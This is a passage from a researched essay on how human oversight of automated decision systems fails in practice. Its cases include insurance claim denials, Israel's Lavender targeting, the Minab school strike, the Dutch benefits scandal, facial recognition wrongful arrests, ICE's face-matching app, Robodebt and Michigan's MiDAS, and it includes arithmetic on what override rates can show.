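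Cigna's doctors also worked under time pressure outside PxDx. According to a 2024 ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, an American doctors' group, the company's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance and four and a half minutes for hospital discharge decisions. Four minutes is 200 times the reported average for PxDx, but Debby Day, a former medical director, recalled colleagues protesting that they could not do the job well in that time.

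### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the news site Local Call, is based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war that began in October 2023. They said the Lavender system rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant and, at its peak, marked 37,000 people as potential targets. One officer, identified as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant, mainly to check that the target was a man. If so, the army would permit a strike on his home, subject to an assessment of the likely harm to others. B. felt he had added nothing except a "stamp of approval".

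The officers said the army dropped closer checks after intelligence staff, about two weeks into the war, examined a few hundred of Lavender's results by hand and found 90% of them correct. Checking a sample measures a system's average accuracy, but it does not help anyone recognise which later results are wrong. The remaining check could hardly do so either. If a militant had given an old phone to his brother, the check would not reveal the mistake. B. also said that on days with too few targets, officers lowered the score needed for an attack. The 90% figure was then of little use, because people with lower scores were presumably more likely to be civilians.

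Some officers defended this practice. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that wartime leaves no time to investigate every junior militant, so the army has to accept the machine's margin of error. The first argument has some force because grief and anger affect judgement. But although it supports using software, it is not a reason to bomb someone's home before a calmer analyst has looked at the intelligence behind the score.

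The Israeli military (IDF) denies the central claims. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, finds the two accounts at least partly compatible, because in both, software gathers the information before a human gets involved. The accounts still conflict over whether that human does any real analysis.

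Even if the directives say what the IDF says they do, officers under pressure could have ignored them. The Austrian employment service's written procedures left the same doubt about what its advisers did in practice. The six first-hand witnesses are substantial evidence, but they are anonymous. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the IDF's systems. Human Rights Watch (2024), which examined Lavender and three other Israeli tools, also worried about the quality of the underlying data. More time would not have helped an analyst who could consult only the same faulty data.

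### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, an openly partisan newsletter, writes that reports put the death toll at 150 to 175, including at least 123 children. President Trump at first blamed Iran.

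The American forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one target every minute and a half, but many teams work at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school.

Most public information about the causes of the strike comes from officials who described an unreleased Pentagon review to Bloomberg. According to Erfan's summary of their account, the investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. Some headlines go further. The French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* attributes the strike to Palantir's AI in its title, although its summary says only that excessive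 use of Maven contributed.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

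The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its findings. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members who had taken part. In July, however, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the Pentagon had put off a related intelligence review. Members of Congress demanded the results on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released the review when Erfan wrote about it in September.

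Amodei may be right that a human decides, and nothing the officials told Bloomberg contradicts this. But if the satellite image was out of date, an officer could have studied it for an hour and still approved the target. The hour would have helped only if the officer had used it to get a newer image or to ask someone who knew what the building had become.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

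From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to score childcare benefit applications by the risk that they were incorrect. Officials manually checked the highest-scoring applications. They had time to open the files, but Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that they received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

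An official in this position knew that the computer had flagged a family, but not why. Had the official been told that the number of childcare hours looked implausible, they could have checked the hours with the nursery and closed the case. Without a reason, they could only go through everything until they found a problem. They often would find one, because parents had to document their hours, contracts and payments. For years the tax authority also took an all-or-nothing approach, so parents who could not prove they had paid a small part of the costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit. A thorough check under such a rule was likely to seem to confirm the flag even when the family had done nothing dishonest.

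The officials also had no way to detect discrimination. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and later imposed a fine of €2.75 million. An official who saw only the selected files might have noticed many foreign names, but could not have known that nationality had contributed to their selection.

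The scandal harmed tens of thousands of families, pushed many of them deep into debt, and led the government to resign in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause. Officials also pursued whole groups of parents on their own suspicions, and the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayment rule until 2019. Telling officials the reasons for each score would not have changed that rule, but it might have led one of them to ask why a parent's nationality was among the reasons.

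The experiments on explanations give some grounds for caution here, since a reason can mislead the person who reads it. The EDPS recommends that systems give overseers both a rationale and a confidence score, which indicates how reliable an output is. A confidence score would probably not help the cleaner, and her caseworker would learn more by phoning the employer. Software that has counted her wages twice can still give a high score to the finding that she earns too much, because nothing in its data shows that the total is wrong.

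### When disagreeing costs more than agreeing

Even a caseworker who is certain about the duplicated month has to depart from the recommendation to approve the claim. The EDPS points out that people in this position may hold back because the system could later turn out to be right. If the caseworker approves the claim and the cleaner does earn too much, the caseworker will be held responsible for the overpayment. Accepting a wrong refusal is safer for the caseworker, because the error may never be discovered, and if it is, the office can blame the software.

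Sometimes the people who are supposed to oversee a system have no power over it. In 2020, when the pandemic had stopped school exams, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust the grades teachers had predicted. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had expected. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements.

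Clerks in Polish job centres could overrule the computer that profiled unemployed people. From 2014, it sorted them into three profiles, based on 24 pieces of information such as age, sex, disability and time out of work. The profile determined what help a person could receive, and people in the third profile, rated furthest from finding a job, could get very little. A clerk interviewed each person, entered the answers and could then change the profile. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group that studied the system, criticised how seldom this happened. Clerks reportedly changed about 0.58% of profiles, or roughly one in 170.

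Researchers attributed the low figure partly to a lack of time, clerks' fear of how their superiors would react, and a belief that the computer was objective. These explanations are hard to separate, because a clerk with many people waiting has little reason to start an argument with a manager. The figure may also understate how often clerks influenced the result, since a clerk who thought someone belonged in a different profile could have recorded a borderline answer differently and obtained that profile without an override. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system because essential rules about it were in a ministerial regulation rather than a statute. The government abolished the system in 2019.

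The British Home Office put similar pressure on officials through its paperwork. Its immigration enforcement tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, recommends which cases officials should pursue and what action they should take. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 through freedom of information requests reportedly show that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one. The Home Office says that the tool applies rules and helps staff prioritise their work, and that an official reviews every recommendation.

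Requiring officials to explain why they rejected a tool's recommendation discourages arbitrary decisions and can reveal where the tool goes wrong. But accepting a recommendation to remove someone from the country can be just as arbitrary, and may do far more damage. If each explanation takes five minutes, a caseworker who handles forty cases a day and disagrees with a quarter of them needs an extra 50 minutes. The working day is already too short for that, even if the caseworker is allowed to disagree.

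Performance measures can have the same effect. ProPublica found that Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. A doctor who took the time to open the files would have fallen behind on that count.

### What an override rate can show

Clerks in Poland changed 0.58% of the computer's profiles. That looks damning, but how damning depends on how many profiles were wrong. Suppose the computer produces 100,000 profiles and 10% of them, or 10,000, are wrong. The clerks would change 580. Even if every change corrected a real mistake, they would catch only 5.8% of the mistakes and miss the other 9,420.

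The general rule follows from the fact that reviewers cannot correct more errors than the number of outputs they change:

share of errors caught ≤ override rate ÷ system's error rate

This is a maximum. If only half of the clerks' changes were improvements, they caught 2.9% of the errors, and they also introduced 290 new ones. The 10% is only an assumption for the sake of the example, and the result depends heavily on it:

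| Assumed error rate of the system | Most errors that reviewers can have caught at an override rate of 0.58% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 11.6% |
| 1% | 58% |
| 0.58% or less | 100% |

The last row contains the obvious defence of a low override rate, which is that the system may be accurate. If only one profile in 200 was wrong, the clerks could have found every mistake. But an agency that offers this defence should be able to support it with evidence other than how rarely its staff disagreed with the system. Otherwise its argument is circular, because it infers the system's accuracy from the low override rate and then uses that accuracy to explain the rate.

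The defence is not very convincing for Poland. It would be remarkable if 24 pieces of information could sort unemployed people correctly more than 99% of the time. But the true error rate is difficult to calculate, because people can reasonably disagree about which profile a jobseeker belongs in. It is easier to calculate for something like the cleaner's income, where the software's answer can be checked against payslips.

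The reversal rate and the error rate also have to cover the same decisions. Cigna's doctors see only the claims that the software has not already paid, which by the company's figures are about 6% of those it checks. Even if the doctors reversed every proposed denial, they would change only about 6% of the software's outputs. To judge whether they protect patients, one should therefore compare the share of proposed denials they reverse with the share that were wrong.

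A higher override rate would not prove that the reviewers are doing well. Suppose the cleaner's city finds that its software gets 10% of claims wrong and that its caseworkers change 8% of the results. The caseworkers may have corrected four fifths of the errors, or they may have corrected none and changed 8% of the claims from right to wrong. To find out, someone has to sample the files, including those the caseworkers left unchanged, and work out the correct results without seeing the score or the caseworker's decision.

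## Required checks that are skipped

Even a caseworker who has the time, the payslips and the authority to approve the cleaner's claim may send the refusal without making the comparison that the city's procedure requires.

In a welfare office, a skipped check like this seldom leaves public evidence. Police work is better documented, particularly in the United States, because people wrongly arrested after a face recognition search can sue, and their lawsuits reveal what the detectives did and did not do.

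### From a match to an arrest

A facial recognition search usually starts with a still image of a suspect, such as one from a shop's security camera. Software compares the face with photos in a database, such as earlier arrest photos, and returns the most similar ones. If the culprit's photo is not in the database, any match is wrong, however good the software is. Police policies therefore often treat a match only as a lead, which can justify investigating someone but not arresting them.

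Before an arrest, a trained examiner should compare the images, and detectives should then look for evidence that does not depend on the suspect's face, such as fingerprints or phone location data. The second check matters more because facial recognition software picks out lookalikes. An examiner can reject poor matches, but an innocent person may resemble the culprit closely enough to convince the examiner too.

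Witnesses have the same difficulty. In a lineup of six photos, a witness who guesses at random will pick an innocent suspect one time in six. But if software picked the suspect from a huge database because they look like the culprit, and officers chose the other five from a written description, the suspect will probably look the most like the culprit. Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several of the people arrested, count at least seven wrongful arrests in which a face recognition result tainted a lineup in this way.

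### Robert Williams in Detroit

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for allegedly stealing watches, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Software had wrongly matched his driver's licence photo to video from the shop. Police then showed a photo lineup to a security contractor, who picked Williams out. The contractor had seen the thief only on the video, so he or she was repeating the software's comparison. Police did not search for independent evidence, although nothing except his face connected Williams with the theft.

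The magistrate's approval of the arrest warrant should have been another safeguard. However, Williams's lawsuit accused the detective of misleading the magistrate by leaving facts out of the application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. A magistrate who does not know how police found a suspect has little reason to ask what other evidence they have.

The ACLU says Detroit had no policy on face recognition at the time. In a statement published by WXYZ, a local television station, the police department said that its general policies on technology, suspect identification and arrests applied, and that it wrote a specific policy afterwards. Officers already needed probable cause for an arrest, but they may not have had written instructions about face recognition matches.

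The new policy did not solve the problem. According to Metro Times, a Detroit newspaper, it allowed police to use matches only as tips and never as the sole basis for an arrest, yet police arrested Porcha Woodruff on a faulty match in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. Metro Times also says police arrested Michael Oliver on a faulty match under the newer policies, but this seems to be wrong, because Yu and Wessler date his arrest to July 2019, before Williams's. The "sole basis" rule left a gap, because a detective who added a lineup could argue that the match was no longer the only evidence.

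### The settlement of June 2024

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as White reported for the Associated Press in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). It did not admit liability, but it accepted new rules, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) sets out in full. The required sequence is now as follows:

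1. A detective can request a search only when investigating a robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or serious home invasion.
2. If an examiner finds a possible match, a second examiner and a supervisor must agree, and all three sign.
3. The examiners' report warns that the match does not identify anyone. It includes the original image and any edited version, and lists anything that makes the result less reliable, such as poor light.
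4. Before holding a photo lineup, police need independent and reliable evidence against the suspect. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the officer showing the photos must not know which one is the suspect.
5. A match and a successful lineup together are still not enough for an arrest. Police need further independent evidence and written approval from two commanding officers, and they must attach the examiners' report to any warrant request.

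These rules address nearly everything that went wrong for Williams. Under them, police could not run the search for an ordinary theft of watches, a contractor who had only seen the video could not act as a witness, and the magistrate would learn about the match. Officers who break the rules face dismissal, and the court can enforce the settlement until June 2028. The department also had to audit arrests that followed matches since February 2017 and tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.

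Yu and Wessler's list of known wrongful arrests includes none in Detroit after Woodruff's. This is encouraging, but a wrongful arrest can take years to become public, and Detroit now allows searches for fewer crimes. The department's weekly reports to its civilian board must give the number of searches and leads, but not how many leads pointed to the wrong person, so the city may not learn from them whether the examiners catch false matches.

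### How often police skip the check

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) is the best evidence that the problem extends beyond Detroit. According to a summary in Biometric Update, a trade publication, the newspaper found in police records that 15 of the 23 departments with detailed records had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Another 17 departments provided too little detail to show whether they had done the same.

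The figure of 15 out of 23 counts departments, so a department that did this once counts the same as one that did it every week. Some of the people arrested may also have been guilty. The proportion is still high, and the departments that kept poor records may well be no better.

The Post also examined eight known wrongful arrests. *Arrested by AI*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot, reports that police failed to collect key evidence in five cases, relied on problematic witness statements in six, and ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three. Fortune (2025) notes that seven of the eight people were Black. Automation bias may explain why an officer trusts a false match, but it doesn't fully explain why an officer fails to collect evidence they know the case needs.

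Some of the skipped checks would have been very easy. Yu and Wessler report that New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In Nijeer Parks's case in New Jersey, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

### Six months in jail after an email

The case of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, shows how a face recognition match can lose its warning label as it passes between organisations. Someone had impersonated customers at bank branches in Maryland and withdrawn thousands of dollars. According to Yu and Wessler, a bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face recognition search and replied with Williams's name.

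The investigator told police in one county that the name came from face recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, who was already a suspect in the first county. Detectives will find it hard to follow a rule against relying on matches if nobody tells them there was a match.

The detectives could still have checked whether Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, had been in Maryland. Instead, they compared the photos themselves and thought the two women looked alike. Williams was arrested in June 2021, about 17 months after the last withdrawal, and spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last charges. The detectives had those 17 months to look for an alibi, so an emergency can't explain why they didn't. This account comes from Williams's lawyers.

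### New cases in 2025 and 2026

A recent Kentucky ruling concerns a police department that reportedly did have a rule on face recognition matches. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that, according to his complaint, department policy allowed officers to use matches only as leads, not to establish a suspect's identity.

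On 6 November 2026 a federal judge allowed the case against the detective, Ryan Kilmer, to continue. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages claims unless they violated clearly established rights. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided what he did. But the judge saw good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Detroit's requirement to attach the examiners' report is meant to prevent this kind of omission.

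Two cases come from the Jacksonville area of Florida. Robert Dillon, from Fort Myers, sued in June 2026 over his arrest for allegedly trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on his behalf, accuses police of letting an error-prone system "stand in for an investigation". The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) also alleges that police concealed evidence that he could not have committed the crime. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes the arrest of a supermarket assistant manager, whom Payne calls Nick, on a false charge of trying to entice a 13-year-old girl online. The case cost him $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter.

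In a similar British case, police arrested Alvi Choudhury in January 2026 for a burglary committed 100 miles from where he was at the time. This account comes from *Automated facial recognition software* by Doughty Street Chambers, whose members include his barrister, who is pursuing a claim against Thames Valley Police. The same source also cites a December 2025 report by the National Physical Laboratory, which found that in some circumstances the software was more likely to match Black and Asian people incorrectly than white people.

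By June 2026 the ACLU of Florida knew of 15 wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false matches. This is a minimum, because some people may never learn that a software match led police to them, and some may plead guilty. An error rate can't be calculated from this count because nobody knows how many searches American police have run or how many led them to the right person.

### Live matches in London

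Police using live face recognition have only moments to check a match. Cameras scan a crowd, and software compares each face with a watchlist. When the software raises an alert, an officer looks at the two images and decides whether colleagues should stop the person.

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials and analysed 42 matches for a report published in 2019. Officers judged 16 of the matches not credible and tried to act on the other 26, but four people disappeared into the crowd. Identity checks on the 22 people they stopped showed that 14 of the matches were wrong and eight were right.

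The officers rejected over a third of the alerts, so they were not simply approving every one. But almost two thirds of the people they stopped were the wrong people, which suggests that a quick look at two faces is a weak check. Fussey and Murray also noticed that officers tended to presume they should intervene. The identity check on the street then caught these mistakes because it gave officers information other than the person's face. The 14 people wrongly stopped lost some time and privacy, but far less than the six months Kimberlee Williams lost.

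The trial figures are now out of date. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police recorded ten false alerts from more than three million faces, and 962 arrests. The software has clearly improved, but officers who almost never see a false alert may find it harder to recognise one. The force has since begun a pilot that gives 100 officers phone-based face recognition, according to Crow's Nest's surveillance news digest *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026).

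### Face matching by US immigration officers

Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) already run such searches in the street with an app called Mobile Fortify, which became public knowledge in June 2025. An officer points a phone at someone, and the app searches about 200 million images. According to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, it returns a name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has ordered the person's deportation.

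The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which collects documents and reporting on US immigration policy, cites an internal privacy analysis by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department. According to the analysis, people cannot refuse the scan, and the government keeps the photos for 15 years even if they match nobody. Officers can use the app on citizens as well as foreigners. They had used it in the field about 100,000 times by February 2026, according to the magazine WIRED.

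The privacy analysis also describes a second check, in which the officer can scan the person's fingerprints if the face search finds no match. A search that finds the wrong person still produces a match, so it does not lead to this check. Fingerprints would be more useful for confirming a match before an officer detains anyone.

ICE reportedly gives a match more weight than documents. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that a match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, "including a birth certificate", if the app identifies the person as a foreigner. This is a political opponent's account of what officials said, not a published ICE rule. DHS responded publicly in October 2025 that it would not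 "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods".

ICE would have good reason to check a birth certificate further, since it has no photo and could belong to someone else, but that does not make the app's match reliable. In testimony described in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, a border official said the app had returned two different names for a woman officers had detained in Oregon in 2025. Both were wrong. An officer who saw both names would know that the app had made at least one mistake, even without knowing who she was.

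If Thompson's account is accurate, the agency has told officers that they need not make the check, which is worse than officers skipping it. Stanley, an ACLU policy analyst, contrasts this with American police, who widely recognize that face recognition results need careful treatment. The practice is also spreading. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reports that ICE plans to give a face-matching app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. A related app for local police, released in 2025, shows the officer an instruction rather than a lead to investigate: either contact ICE to detain the person or let them go.

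### Two people must confirm, with an exception

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people, usually from a distance, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. Under the text published by the European Commission, a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule will take effect in December 2027, along with the other duties for stand-alone high-risk systems.

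The requirement that two people confirm a match does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Article 14's general oversight duties still apply to those systems.

There is a reasonable case for the exception when police use live cameras. A suspect or a missing child can be gone before a second officer looks at the images, and four people in the London trials got away even without that delay. At a border, a wrong match may lead only to a closer look at a passport, which one officer can do.

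A second examiner's check may also add little. Suppose one examiner wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If two examiners erred independently, both would wrongly confirm only 4%. But they are comparing the same two faces, and a strong resemblance will tend to fool both, so the true figure could be much closer to 20%. The second examiner's judgement will be even less independent if they can see that a colleague has already approved the match.

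The argument against the exception is that it covers the uses in which a mistake can get someone detained or deported. The Act does not say what makes the requirement disproportionate, so a government could exempt its whole police force in advance without showing that any particular search was urgent. The exception also requires nothing in place of the second person. If a second person's check is too weak, lawmakers should require better evidence instead of letting one officer confirm the match alone.

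The exception is easier to defend for live searches that lead only to a brief identity check than for searches of recorded images. Detectives who have had a photo for months can take a few minutes to get a colleague's opinion. The Act's exception does not distinguish between the two kinds of search, but a national law that uses the exception could.

Article 26 bars police from acting against someone solely because of a match from recorded images, but this may not ensure that they have independent evidence. As under Detroit's earlier policy, police could add a photo lineup and argue that they had not relied solely on the match.

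## Human review after the decision

An office can also let software decide every claim and have a person review a decision only if the claimant objects. The GDPR guarantees this kind of review for some automated decisions, and the British rules of 2025 rely on it even more.

Someone who got the right decision gains nothing from a second look, so reviewing decisions only when people object lets the office spend its staff time on disputed files. People who object also bring new information. The cleaner knows that her former employer paid her only once for the month in question, which the payroll records do not show. But she now has to get the mistake corrected, and the refusal stands while she tries.

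### What it takes to object

The cleaner needs to receive a notice telling her she can ask for a human review. The Dutch data protection authority surveyed 1,480 residents and found that nearly two in five didn't know they had a right to human intervention, PPC Land reported in 2026.

She also needs to know the reasons for the decision. A letter that states only "your income is too high" leaves her guessing whether the office made a mistake or she misunderstood the limit. If the letter listed her income month by month, she could probably find the error in a minute.

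Then she needs time to get payslips from an employer she no longer works for, and money to pay the rent until the office replies. If she has to move out in the meantime, winning the appeal will not get her flat back. The reviewer must also have access to the payslips and the authority to change the result.

The share of claimants who have all five may be small, even if each is fairly common. If 80% of claimants had each one, and having one didn't affect the chance of having another, only about 33% would have all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice, people who lack one tend to lack others, because someone without savings often can't take time off or pay for advice. The share with all five would then be higher than 33%, but the people left out would mostly be the poorest.

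### Robodebt

Australia applied this arrangement to hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients under a scheme popularly called Robodebt. The Department of Human Services began the scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010. The minister for social services had proposed it as a budget measure, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023.

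Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so recipients had to report their earnings fortnightly. The software took a person's annual income from tax data and divided it by 26. If the result did not match what the person had reported, the software automatically raised a debt, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops working and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. The student's income for the year is A$26,000. Averaging spreads this over 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so the student seems to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, pointed out on the website Austaxpolicy that the method assumes stable earnings all year. Stable earnings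 are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

Officials used to investigate such discrepancies before claiming money back. Robodebt left most of that work to the recipients. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how they had to disprove the debt, often with payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. The department had the legal power to demand those documents itself. Its letters gave no reasons and no phone number, and the department refused to review a debt if the recipient could not produce the documents.

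A human review under these rules could do little for someone who had thrown away old payslips, because without them the reviewer had only the same average from which the debt had been calculated.

The scheme continued for about three years after heavy public criticism in late 2016. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that by then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, which may include some whose debts did not depend on averaging. The inquiry found that people had taken out loans, used credit cards or spent their pension savings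 to repay money they did not owe.

In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the inquiry's verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" and that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". The lack of human checks was only part of the problem, because officials involved in the process knew the scheme had no legal basis and kept quiet. The report's preface, reproduced in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, condemns "dishonesty and collusion" to hide this.

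In September 2025 the Australian government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation to settle a class action over an automated system. A month earlier, the Commonwealth Ombudsman had criticised another such system, which cancelled the payments of jobseekers who had not met their obligations. A 2022 law had let officials decide whether to cancel someone's payments, but the system kept cancelling them without any official making that decision. The Ombudsman counted 964 jobseekers who had unlawfully lost their payments this way.

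### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan went further than Australia by accusing people of fraud. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared employers' records with claimants' and flagged possible fraud.

The system then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's mailbox on the benefits website, according to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. Many recipients had no reason to look there, particularly if they had stopped claiming. They had 10 days to answer before the system sent a letter charging them with fraud, and another 30 days to appeal. After that, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

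One claimant, whom Northern Express calls Martin, had a part-time job that paid her every two weeks. The agency wanted weekly figures, so she halved each payment. Her employer reported her actual pay for each week, and the numbers did not match. A caseworker could probably have cleared up the mismatch in one phone call, but the computer issued a fraud finding without any human review. She won her appeal after a year and a half, and learned only at the end what she had supposedly done.

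Michigan's state auditor found in 2016 that the unemployment agency had not properly notified people it accused of fraud, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). When people did appeal, the agency's fraud finding was upheld only 8% of the time.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015 and later reviewed its past findings. The Guardian reported that the agency first reviewed 22,427 cases the computer had decided and found 93% of them wrong. The agency then reviewed cases in which staff had played some part. Its progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the results for about half of these.

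| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 22,427 | about 93% |
| Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 of about 28,000 | 47.5% |

Some sources also give a figure of 44% for the second group, possibly because the rest of the review brought the rate down. Either way, the agency reversed findings about half as often when staff had been involved. This is some evidence that human involvement helped, but the agency did not assign cases to staff at random, so staff may have handled cases in which fraud was more likely.

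More surprisingly, almost half of the findings with staff involvement were reversed. This is partly because, in 72% of these reversals, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over three months and concluded that they had worked in some weeks without reporting it. Robodebt made much the same mistake. Staff who followed the agency's method would have repeated the error however carefully they read the file. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

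Another 15% of the reversals happened because the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information. In a further 7.5%, the information had arrived after the decision and was already in the file. Contacting the claimant earlier, or waiting longer before deciding, could have prevented these mistakes.

A reversal does not always mean that the claimant was honest. The agency reversed the cases with averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and it admitted that employers often did not. Some people who had cheated may therefore have benefited. But an agency that cannot show which weeks someone worked has no good basis for accusing them of fraud.

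The number of victims is also less certain than many accounts suggest. University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) writes that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but the agency says that 40,000 is the number of people whose cases it was reviewing. If the reversal rate for cases with staff involvement stayed at 47.5%, there would be about 34,000 wrong findings in total, with some people subject to more than one. The victims waited nearly nine years for the $20 million settlement that the state agreed to.

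### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In medicine, even a quick appeal can come too late. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). His estate now leads a lawsuit against the insurer's parent company, UnitedHealth.

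Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to American public health insurance for older people. The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar earlier patients. Potter describes internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected number of days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If that is right, an employee who agreed with the patient's doctor had a strong reason not to act on that view.

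A patient can challenge a refusal at four levels. An independent review organisation reviews the case and, if asked, reconsiders it. The patient can then appeal to an administrative judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth made this route useless. They allege that as soon as a patient won, the company sent another denial and the patient had to start again, and that if someone got close to the end, the company paid, so that no case became ready for a court.

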